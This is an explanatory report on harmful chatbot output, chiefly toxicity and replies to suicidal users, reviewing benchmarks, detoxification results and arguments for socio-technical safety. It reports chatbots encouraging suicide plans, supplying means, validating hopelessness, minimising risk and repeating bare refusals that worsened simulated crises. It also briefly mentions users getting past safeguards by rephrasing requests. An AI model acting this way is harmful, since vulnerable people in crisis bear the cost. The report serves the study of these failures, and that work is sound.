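# Toxic and self-harm-related output from language models, and the case for socio-technical mitigation

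## Harmful output from chatbots and the points where it can be reduced

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, run on a large language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. People ask chatbots for code and recipes, and also tell them about their lives. Companion chatbots, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, offer an ongoing personal relationship rather than help with tasks. Some of the people who write to either kind are thinking about suicide or self-harm.

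A chatbot can harm people with abusive output, such as insults, slurs or threats. It can also answer a person at risk in a way that makes matters worse, even if the answer is polite.

### From web text to product

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first collect an immense amount of text from the internet and filter out some of the harmful or duplicated material. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings until it predicts this text well. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but has no consistent way of answering people. Developers give it one through fine-tuning, in which they train it further on chosen examples, then reward some of its answers and penalise others. When the rewards are based on human raters' preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from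 human feedback, or RLHF.

People never use this model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and content processing. The product's operator, which may be the developer or another company that pays to use the model, can also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. The instructions might set a name, a tone and some subjects to avoid.

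Pretraining does not separate good text from bad. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a model which accurately reproduces its training text will also reproduce the abuse in it. Such a model can therefore do well on its training objective and still harm the people who read its output. Models can give dangerous advice for a related reason. The objective is based on how likely a sentence is, and a likely sentence may be false, or true but disastrous in the setting where it appears. The web contains replies to despairing people from nurses, novelists and strangers who felt the same way, and pretraining gives the nurses' replies no special weight.

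Fine-tuning suppresses much of the harmful output from chatbots but does not eliminate it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get such output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

### What the two terms cover

Perspective API, a free scoring tool that Google's Jigsaw unit made for websites with comment sections, defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Discourse, a maker of forum software, uses nearly the same wording in the guide to its Perspective plugin. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw described how Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used the tool to test their models' output and to cut harmful training data. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*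 gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, but the benchmarks that adopted Perspective's definition still use it.

Defining toxicity as language that may make someone leave a discussion suits forums, where several people are talking. It fits a private conversation with a chatbot rather poorly, because the problem for someone in crisis may be that they stay in the conversation.

Weidinger and colleagues found no single agreed definition of toxic speech, and noted that the same word can be a slur from one speaker and a self-description from another ("queer" is their example). Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue more broadly that the meaning of "harm" depends on whom a developer asks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Guardians and Offenders*, distinguish explicit toxicity, such as swearing, from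 implicit toxicity, which uses euphemism, sarcasm or metaphor. Most of the 372 studies they reviewed deal with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label.

Self-harm-related output is text that provides means for suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, encourages them, or fails to respond to signs of risk. Unlike toxicity, a failure to respond cannot be judged from the reply alone, because it depends on what the user wrote. A user who writes "This deadline is killing me", for example, does not need to be referred to a crisis line. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a test set of indirect expressions of distress, therefore begins by sorting the user's message into one of four categories: harmless figure of speech, general distress, self-injury without a wish to die, or suicidal intent. It separates the last two because self-injury is not necessarily evidence of suicidal intent.

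### Four ways a reply can harm a person at risk

A chatbot's reply can supply information that makes a suicide attempt easier. It can encourage an attempt by praising a plan or making death sound beautiful. It can validate hopelessness by agreeing with beliefs that lead a person towards suicide, such as that nothing will improve or that others would be better off without them. It can also fail to respond to the danger by changing the subject, playing down the risk or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human help.

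The last two can occur without any offensive words. Suppose someone writes late in the evening that they are tired of trying, that nothing will change and that their friends would get on fine without them. A chatbot might answer, "That makes sense. After the year you've had, hoping for more would only hurt," or, "Long day! Shall we pick a film to take your mind off it?" In the first answer the chatbot agrees that there is no hope, and in the second it treats the remark about friends as small talk, but a filter that looks for insults would catch neither.

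How often this happens is partly known. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, a study from Singapore's media regulator IMDA and the research group FAR.AI, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each on six products. Another language model played the users, six characters ranging from a girl of 13 to a widow of 68, either thinking about suicide or already planning it. A third model, GPT-5.4, then flagged harmful replies of nine types. Eight of the types fit the four ways above. Grouped accordingly, the average numbers of flags per conversation for the companion apps (three Character.AI characters and Replika) come out like this:

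| Way of harming | Reply types flagged by Liao and colleagues | User thinking about suicide | User planning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving means | harmful methods and instructions | under 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Encouraging | advancing toward harmful action; glorification and normalisation | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Validating hopelessness | validating harmful beliefs | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Failing to respond | minimising or deflecting; denying user risk; substituting professional care; human connection displacement | 7.2 | 11.5 |
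| None of the four | shame and stigma induction | 1.4 | 0.3 |

Only the bottom row looks much like toxicity, and it is small. Failing to respond is the largest row at both stages, but its size should be treated with some caution. The row pools four types, and the largest of them at the planning stage, "substituting professional care", was the only harmful type whose definition the study's expert reviewers disputed, with four of six agreeing with it. The row is still the largest without that type. The first two rows, however, rise most in proportion once the user is planning. Encouraging grows more than sevenfold, and giving means goes from almost nothing to nearly one flag per conversation.

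A chatbot's warmth is a poor guide to its safety. When users were at the stage of thinking about suicide, the companion apps listened without judgement about 60% as often as the general-purpose chatbots, but pointed to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still drew five or more flags in 82.5% of them. In one conversation, it assured a simulated widow who had voiced a passive wish to die that the thought was "honest, not bad", and declined to suggest a doctor.

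Validation complicates definitions of harmful output because crisis workers validate people all the time. *VEILED-SH* lists it among the recommended responses, along with clarifying, refusing, advising, de-escalating and redirecting. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of real conversations, also considers it appropriate for a chatbot to acknowledge a suicidal user's painful feelings. The chatbots in those logs did so 66.2% of the time, and they discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help 56.4% of the time. A chatbot should acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the conclusion the person draws from it, but people often express both in one sentence. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that is false or harmful, makes the model more likely to endorse both.

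A refusal can also make a crisis worse, even though it contains nothing toxic. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) sorted into groups 51,693 replies that had worsened a simulated crisis, in scenarios including addiction, anorexia and suicide. The largest group, 35.1%, played down the user's distress. A much smaller group of 810 replies, nearly all from Llama 4 Maverick, consisted of "I can't help with that" repeated over and over.

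It is harder to specify what a chatbot should do instead. A direct question about suicidal thoughts is a common first step in mental health first aid, and in the tests by Liao and colleagues both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 asked one in their first reply to the teenage girl. But some people decline help, and *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) did not score replies to them as right or wrong, on the ground that no single reply is correct. It did treat dropping the referral after the user refuses it, and presenting the chatbot as the user's support in place of other help, as possibly harmful. Both behaviours show up only over several messages, which is why *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) codes user and chatbot turns in pairs across long conversations.

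### The two harms in the taxonomy of 2021

Researchers had a category for toxicity well before they had one for self-harm. Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, finished their report in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and sorted 21 risks into six areas. They gave toxic language its own entry in the first area, "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity", and marked it as a risk already observed. One of their examples is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after it produced hate speech and denied the Holocaust.

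The report has no separate entry for self-harm, but the topic comes up in three other areas. Under "Information Hazards", the report describes a model that truthfully answers a question about means of self-harm and so misses the chance to recommend a helpline. Under "Misinformation Harms", it cites a real test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should end their life, and the chatbot replied, "I think you should". Under "Human-Computer Interaction Harms", it gives an invented example of a chatbot that tells an anxious, lonely user that it is a qualified therapist.

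These cases are scattered across the taxonomy because it groups risks by what produces them. The first case comes from sensitive facts in the training text, the second from a training objective that does not account for truth, and the third from a product that seems human. Reducing self-harm-related output in 2021 would have required work on all three causes at once. However, the same report says that the place where a risk begins may not be the best place to stop it, and that a measure further along can be easier to carry out.

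### Where a measure can act

Between the web text and the person reading a reply there are at least seven such places:

- Training data: developers can remove abusive or dangerous text before pretraining, or write examples of good replies for fine-tuning.
- Training objective: they can change which answers earn a reward.
- System prompt: the operator can rewrite the standing instructions, which takes no retraining.
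- Safety classifier: a separate model can score messages for harmful content, so that the product blocks them, reroutes them or escalates, which means moving the conversation towards more help (a direct question about intent, a crisis line, a person).
- Product design: the company can decide who may open an account, what character the chatbot plays, what it remembers and how hard it works to keep people talking.
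- Human staff: trained people can read flagged conversations, step into them, or check the chatbot's answers before and after release.
- Outside institutions and law: crisis services can take over from the chatbot, clinicians can test it, and legislatures and courts can decide what its maker owes to users.

Changes to data, model, instructions or filters are technical measures, meaning a developer can make them without changing who uses the product or who is responsible for it. Surveys of the field tend to focus on these measures. In *Large Language Model Safety*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) group remedies for toxicity by stage (data processing, pre-training, post-training, post-processing) and cover governance in a separate chapter. Weidinger and colleagues instead list product design, public policy and projects with affected communities alongside technical research.

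Developers usually combine several measures so that one catches what another misses, an approach the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls defence-in-depth. This works only if the measures work together. In one Character.AI conversation recorded by Liao and colleagues, the platform's content filter was triggered at turn 18, after the simulated user had described a plan throughout the conversation. The chat resumed as before at turn 19 and never offered a crisis resource.

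It is hard to tell from outside which layer failed. The three Character.AI characters in that study, a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader, ran on the same default model. The cheerleader drew 4.6 flags per conversation for shaming users who were thinking about suicide, while the friend drew almost none, so the character clearly affects the kind of harm. Yet all three drew five or more flags in at least 85% of their conversations. Liao and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was the system prompts, the training, the product design or some other control.

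People disagree about whether technical measures alone, given enough skill and effort, can make a chatbot safe for its users. Some argue that such safety cannot be defined or achieved without also deciding who uses the product, who oversees it and who is accountable when it causes harm.

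## The argument that safety needs socio-technical methods

The case against relying on technical measures alone draws on an older idea from science and technology studies, a field that examines how machines and societies shape each other. Researchers in the field call a system socio-technical when it needs both people and machines to work. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) used the idea to criticise attempts to build fair algorithms, including their own. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) extended the criticism to other areas of AI research. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, then took up the argument in the journal *Science*. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical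 approach can truly limit" the dangers of advanced AI.

A socio-technical approach to chatbots treats the model, its users, its operator and the surrounding institutions as one system. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Whether a text harms someone depends on who reads it, when and in what setting.
2. People dispute what counts as harm, so every label, rule or reward contains someone's choice.
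3. Safety is a property of the whole system, and failures often arise where model, product and organisation meet.
4. So defining and achieving safety takes affected people, domain experts and accountable institutions.

The last step is the conclusion, and it follows only if a developer working alone cannot get the knowledge and authority those people have. The list leaves out this assumption, and much of the disagreement is about it.

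### Who reads the reply

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much the safety of an answer depends on who reads it. They put everyday questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for particular people, using profiles written by professionals in health care and finance. The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user, but about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for people with several problems at once, such as debt, illness and isolation. Scores dropped for all three models in both subjects. No human expert checked o3's ratings, and the questions were not about suicide, so the drop in a crisis conversation could be larger or smaller than two points.

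Cautious advice can fail the reader. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares models' advice with advice from online communities, and finds that the communities give people permission to act where the models do not. A balanced list of options that might suit someone choosing between two jobs may fail someone whose partner hits them.

Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of moving a tool from one social setting to another as if nothing had changed. General-purpose chatbots are designed for use in many settings, so the same model may help with chemistry homework and respond to a lonely person.

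### Who decides what counts as harm

Selbst and colleagues illustrate the second premise with COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed between groups. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally accurate for each group. The choice between these two definitions of fairness depends on which mistakes people think are worse, which mathematics cannot determine. In a criminal court, those may be the mistakes that keep someone locked up.

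A safety classifier for suicidal messages raises the same problem. If its threshold is low, it interrupts people who were joking or grieving, some of whom may stop confiding in anything or anyone. Raising the threshold reduces these interruptions but causes the classifier to miss more people in danger. Engineers can measure both error rates, but they cannot determine from them how many unwanted interruptions are acceptable for each emergency caught. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment, perhaps without noticing. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make a similar argument against RLHF.

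But the premise is weaker for self-harm than for toxicity. When Liao and colleagues showed six experts their definitions of harmful replies to suicidal users, the experts disputed only one, though people who have been suicidal themselves might have disputed more. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should praise a plan for suicide, but people disagree about how soon to mention a crisis line, how often to repeat it after the user has refused, and whether to tell a relative.

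### Accidents without a broken part

The third premise comes from system safety, a branch of engineering developed for aircraft, power plants and other dangerous machinery. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to AI. Her first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety is an emergent property, meaning it arises from how the parts interact and cannot be found by inspecting each part alone.

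Dobbe's example is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing its path. US investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers. They also found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing lorry, and that the design let a driver stop paying attention for long stretches, against the company's own guidance. So the vision system was working as designed, but it was being used on a road it was not built for, by a driver who had come to rely on it.

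Selbst and colleagues describe a similar gap with a hypothetical company that promises courts a risk score with little racial disparity. The promise assumes that judges follow the score, but real judges follow it only sometimes. If they overrule it more often for one group, the court's decisions can still be unfair even when the software meets its specification.

The content filter detected a problem in the Character.AI conversation, but this led to no offer of help, and the conversation resumed. A model can also cause harm while doing exactly what its operator wants. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) describes technical alignment as faithfully carrying out the operator's intentions, and an operator may want long conversations without intending any harm.

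The most recent version of the premise, in Singhal's *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), concerns who sets the standard. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and ties "tolerable" to the current values of society. In their published safety frameworks, AI developers choose the thresholds themselves and then check that the model stays within them. Singhal calls this security, the enforcement of an owner's rules around one component. These frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the criticism applies to self-harm only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because an operator that writes its own policy on crisis replies and grades its chatbot against it has also decided for its users how much risk they should bear.

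### From the premises to other people

Each premise gives a reason to involve different people. If harm depends on the reader, developers need to learn from people who have been at risk and from clinicians who have treated them. If people dispute what counts as harm, someone has to choose a definition openly and be accountable for it. If failures arise from interactions between parts of the system, someone must have the power to change more than the model. Dobbe, following Leveson, calls the arrangement for exercising this power the safety control structure, which includes rules, managers and regulators as well as software.

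Selbst and colleagues concede that no design can include all of society, so they recommend drawing the boundary of the system around at least one social element as well as a technical one. For a crisis feature, that might mean designing the classifier together with the helpline that will receive the calls. They also want designers to ask whether the technology should be built at all, which teams rarely do once they have started from the technology.

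### One reply, three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) turned these ideas into a plan for testing with three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Its worked example is misinformation. An example closer to the subject of this report is a chatbot that, when a user says everything feels like too much, replies, "That sounds exhausting. I'm always here if you want to talk."

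At the capability layer, testers examine the model or its parts in isolation. They send the user's message, collect the reply and score it. This reply contains no insults or dangerous information, and a grader checking for warmth would pass it. A grader checking whether the reply asks about suicide might fail it, depending on how much risk the test message contained. Testers can repeat this thousands of times overnight.

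At the human interaction layer, researchers study how a model's output affects the people who read it. A student in exam week might read a reply, feel a little better and go to bed. A widower might read the same reply at three in the morning, on his fortieth night in a row with the model, and take it as a reason not to ring his daughter. This difference might show up only in interviews, or in a study that follows people for months. Weidinger and colleagues mention isolation from overuse as an effect that may appear only after frequent exposure.

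The systemic layer concerns how millions of such replies affect institutions. At this scale, an effect too small to find in any one user can still matter. Crisis lines might receive fewer calls because people talk to chatbots instead, or more because chatbots refer people to them. A health service might cut its night staff because it assumes patients can talk to a chatbot.

Researchers can work on all the layers at once, but most have worked on the first, capability. When Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023, they found few tests of human interaction or systemic impact. That count is now old, but newer studies don't always involve people either. In the conversations that Liao and colleagues ran, a language model played every user, so they still belong mostly to the capability layer.

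### Insufficient, or secondary?

People who accept the four steps draw two different conclusions from them. The first, the weak thesis, is that technical measures are insufficient. Weidinger and colleagues hold this view, calling capability testing "critical, but insufficient". The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* takes the same position and proposes to extend AI safety work with research on the systems around the model.

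The strong version of the argument is that technical measures are secondary. Dobbe (2025) comes close to this position in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which had already recommended layers of defence beyond the model. Dobbe would first set safety requirements for the whole system in its context of use, then derive the model's requirements from them. On this view, a "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and many safety-critical settings should use simpler, purpose-built tools or no AI. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and classes training methods and guardrails as quality control. It defines the central task as designing social and technical environments in which people can interpret a model's output, control it and hold someone accountable for it.

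Lazar and Nelson's "only" fits either thesis, since a socio-technical approach includes technical work.

"Secondary" is ambiguous too. It can mean that technical work comes later, because someone must decide what to prevent before an engineer can prevent it. Or it can mean that technical work does less good than changes to staffing, access or law. The premises give the two meanings very different support:

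| Premise | "Technical measures are insufficient" | "Technical measures are secondary" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm depends on the reader and setting | Supports it, unless the model can learn enough about both | Little support |
| People dispute what counts as harm | Supports it for defining safety | Supports "later", not "less effective" |
| Safety belongs to the whole system | Supports it for achieving safety | Supports "less effective" only if changes outside the model prevent more harm |

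So the weak thesis follows fairly directly, and the strong one needs a comparison that none of the premises supplies.

The best a priori argument for the strong thesis is the other half of Leveson's lesson, that a component doesn't need to be reliable if the surrounding system catches its errors. Dobbe's example is weather prediction in aviation. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is still safe because crews receive live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

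But a person alone with a chatbot has no equivalent of a pilot to intervene, so the model's reply may be the last chance to prevent harm. For this product, then, "not sufficient" carries over from aviation much better than "not necessary". A defender of the strong thesis can answer that the company chose to offer the conversation without a human nearby. That is true, and the choice matters a great deal, but this doesn't show that the model matters less once millions of people are already using the product that way.

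In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer nobody can use for bad things. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that year, accepted many of their points but not the generalisation. Some measures work best on the model and others on the product or its setting, and choosing between them takes judgement in each case. That seems right for self-harm. Training a model not to give instructions for suicide benefits every product built on it, but training cannot provide staff for a helpline.

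### Objections and replies

Critics complain that "socio-technical" is too vague to be wrong, and there is some evidence for this. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways and labelled each by the behaviour it aimed for. The most common label was "underspecified". Those labels came from titles and abstracts, so some papers may be clearer in their full text. The review also covers a good deal of ordinary technical work on preferences and safety filters, so the vagueness is not limited to socio-technical work.

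*The Missing Variable* (2025) tries to be more precise by listing the attributes of socio-technical systems as interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability. This helps only a little, because the same attributes would also describe natural systems such as rainforests. Leveson's definition of a hazard is more useful. It is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough, and designers should make sure the system never enters it. For a chatbot, one such state might be that a user has described a plan for suicide and the conversation continues without any offer of help. Auditors can search the logs for that state, even if they doubt the vocabulary of emergence, and then ask which part of the system should have prevented it.

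Other critics say the term 'AI safety' is too broad. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana objected to putting threats to human civilisation under the same heading as the diversity of generated pictures. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), by contrast, counts toxicity as clearly part of the field. The label matters little here, because a model's reply can harm a person whether or not the harm is classed as a safety problem.

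A more serious objection is that developers can simply give the model the missing context, such as that a user is isolated and in debt. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. The safety score for the most vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about a point remained between the ratings made with and without the user's profile. It made no significant difference whether they added the facts that professionals considered most relevant or the ones that users said they would be most likely to disclose, because the two lists were nearly the same.

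Two limitations of the study weaken this result. The rater saw a 14-item profile and the models saw at most five of those items, so some of the remaining gap may come from the items they didn't see. The study also left out memory features, which let a chatbot accumulate facts over months, and a better-informed model might close the gap.

de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, give a reason to doubt that it would close completely. Context, they argue, is not a fixed set of facts waiting for someone to enter them. People keep renegotiating what is relevant, and the person who defines "relevant" has already made a political choice. They also accept that every complex system has to leave things out, so the argument cannot be that leaving things out is always wrong. In a crisis the practical difficulty is plainer: a person may hide the most important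 fact, or not know it yet. And even a model that knew everything about the widower would not thereby know whether it may contact his daughter. That depends on his consent, on the law and on whether she would pick up.

So the objection seriously weakens the first premise, which becomes a claim about what models have learned so far. It doesn't affect the other two premises.

Involving more people in a decision does not make them agree. Someone who has been suicidal may want a place to talk that never alerts anyone, while a parent may want to be told at once. Selbst and colleagues warn that a debate over technology often ends because powerful groups have got what they wanted, and that researchers can become "accidental kingmakers" by listening to whoever is easiest to reach. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society at Stanford, reporting on a workshop about socio-technical AI safety, leaves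 open what role community groups should play. Clearer theory does not settle the matter either. Dönmez and Falenska say that their framework can make a choice of values visible but cannot determine which values to choose.

The usual reply is that participation is meant to make decisions legitimate and open to correction, which does not require consensus. Courts, for example, settle disputes between people who go on disagreeing. This defence works well for institutions that publish their reasons, hear appeals and can be held liable, but less well for workshops and advisory panels that can do none of those things. The fourth step of the argument would therefore be stronger if it put "accountable institutions" first.

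The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that few people have tested whether the social measures work. Developers can compare a model with and without a filter, and some technical safety layers have produced measured gains. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) firmly support the socio-technical side in *Unsafe at any AUC*, but they list model audits and documentation among the AI industry's "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They prefer measures such as senior safety staff, rewards for habitual critics and honest reviews after near misses, drawn from studies of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Those studies explain convincingly how organisations overlooked known dangers, but a study that begins with a disaster cannot show how many organisations had the same faults and no disaster, or how much a given remedy would have helped.

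Defenders can say that researchers cannot randomly assign laws to countries, and that some effects take years to appear. This explains why evidence is lacking, but the strong thesis cannot be established without that evidence. The weak thesis could still be true, because a technical measure may be insufficient even if nobody has yet found what to add.

### What would count against each thesis

The weak thesis would be doubtful if tests of a model on its own predicted harm equally well in every setting. Suppose researchers put one model, with the same filters, into a homework app, a companion app and a clinic's website, and followed the users. If harm occurred at the rates the tests had predicted, and knowing more about the users, staff and operator did not improve the predictions, then technical measures would be enough to achieve safety under an agreed definition. The part of the thesis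 about *defining* safety needs a different test, and would be much weaker if users, relatives and clinicians, judging the same replies separately, nearly always agreed on which ones were harmful.

Liao and colleagues' three Character.AI characters provide limited, mixed early evidence. The differences between them fit the weak thesis, but all three had poor results, as one would expect if their shared model mattered most.

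The strong thesis would be weakened if retraining a model or adding a classifier prevented more harm among real users than age limits, human reviewers or legal duties did. The opposite result would support it, as would a finding that the same model harmed far fewer people under one operator than under another. Anyone making such a comparison would have to decide in advance how to divide the credit, because the measures are not always separate. For example, if a law requires a company to install a classifier and fewer users come to harm as a result, the classifier prevented the harm, but the company might not have installed it without the law.

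## Toxicity scores and the models trained to lower them

Technical mitigations are easiest to test on toxicity, because researchers can score a model's output automatically before and after a change. Most of the published scores came from Perspective API, so the value of this evidence depends on what Perspective measures.

### How Perspective API produces a score

People read online comments and mark each one as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or "not sure". *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the comments came from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. A neural network learns to predict the labels from the text. Jigsaw then calibrates the network, converting its raw output into a score from 0 to 1 that should match how often raters call comments with that score toxic. If the calibration works, about 70 of every 100 comments that score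 0.7 are toxic.

A higher score therefore means greater certainty that a text is toxic, not that the abuse is worse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) explains that a score of 0.5 indicates uncertainty and a score of 0.7 indicates less of it. "Shut up, idiot" is a mild insult, but it should score high because nearly every rater would call it rude. A polite paragraph arguing that some group of people should not have children is far worse but could easily score lower.

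In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute even that its scores can be read as probabilities. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a sample in which half the comments were toxic, and hardly any real collection of text is half toxic. In such a sample, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a comment is toxic. If only 5% of the comments are toxic and nothing else changes, the same score means odds of 7 to 57, or a probability of about 11%.

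The labels also differ from the published definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's instructions let raters apply the label for either reason alone. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of each text. It also scores each text without context, so the same words get the same score between old friends and between strangers, even if the harm differs.

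### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to test language models. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic, meaning that they score at least 0.5, and about 77,000 are not. The model being tested writes 25 continuations of each prompt, because it picks its words partly at random. Each continuation is up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and Perspective scores every one.

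Two numbers summarise the result:

- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- *Probability of toxicity* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both metrics depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they can be much higher than the rate at which a single reader would see toxic text. Suppose every continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic. The chance that all 25 are clean is 0.98^25, or about 0.60, so the probability of toxicity is about 0.40. A model that always produced toxic text on 40% of the prompts and never on the others would also score 0.40, but its average reader would see toxic text twenty times as often.

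Gehman and colleagues tested five models, and none did well. On toxic prompts, the models' probabilities of toxicity ranged from 0.82 to 0.90, with GPT-3 at 0.87. On non-toxic prompts, they ranged from 0.44 to 0.60, with the lowest from a model set to write like Wikipedia. Blocking a list of slurs and swearwords lowered GPT-2's probability on toxic prompts only from 0.88 to 0.81, so most of the problem did not come from those words. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text lowered this probability to 0.59.

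The researchers also compared scores from Perspective, a tool built for comment sections, with their own judgement. They agreed with it on 88% of a sample of web documents, but only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output.

### How far the scores fell

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings) on C4, a large collection of web text. They applied three measures to get its toxicity scores as low as they could.

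The first method was to filter the training data. The researchers scored every document for toxicity with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

The second measure, output filtering, screened the model's text without changing the model. For each prompt, the system generated a continuation and scored it with a separate toxicity classifier. It returned the first continuation that scored below 0.01 or, if none of four did, the one with the lowest score.

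The third was a steering method called PPLM, short for "plug and play language model". A small classifier estimates the chance that the text is turning toxic from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes to produce each word. The method then shifts the activations to lower that estimate, while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones.

These are the resulting probabilities of toxicity:

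| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Steering only | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Training filter, 85% of documents kept | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter, 57% kept | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training filter, 22% kept | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter only | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

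The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 is a big success by the benchmark's own standard. Output filtering alone did more than the strictest training filter, and it needs no retraining. Steering, the most elaborate of the three methods, did not lower this metric any further once the other two were in place, though it lowered the expected maximum toxicity a little more.

The training filter had an advantage, however. Perspective chose which documents to remove and then graded the model trained on what was left. Welbl and colleagues chose it as the filter because it most closely matched the evaluation, which makes sense for lowering a score and less sense for finding out what the score is worth. (They did use a different classifier for the output filter, to avoid having Perspective on both sides there.)

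The strictest filter discarded 78% of C4, although only 0.6% of the collection's documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. This filtering also reduced the model's general ability. The model predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered text, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

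### What human raters thought of the results

The researchers then showed human raters 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters per text, and asked whether each continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. They oversampled texts with high scores, which had become rare, and weighted the results to correct for this. On average, the human toxicity ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, so the measures did reduce abuse as well as the scores.

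Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, human raters judged a far smaller share toxic after detoxification than before. With the strongest detoxification measures, most of these texts were false alarms.

Detoxifying a model makes a toxicity classifier's flags less reliable, partly because toxic texts become rarer. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 80 of them and 9 harmless ones, so about 90% of its flags are correct. If detoxification leaves only 5 toxic texts in 1,000, the same classifier flags 4 of them and about 10 harmless ones. Most of its flags are now wrong, so a developer who keeps trying to remove flagged texts will mostly be removing harmless ones.

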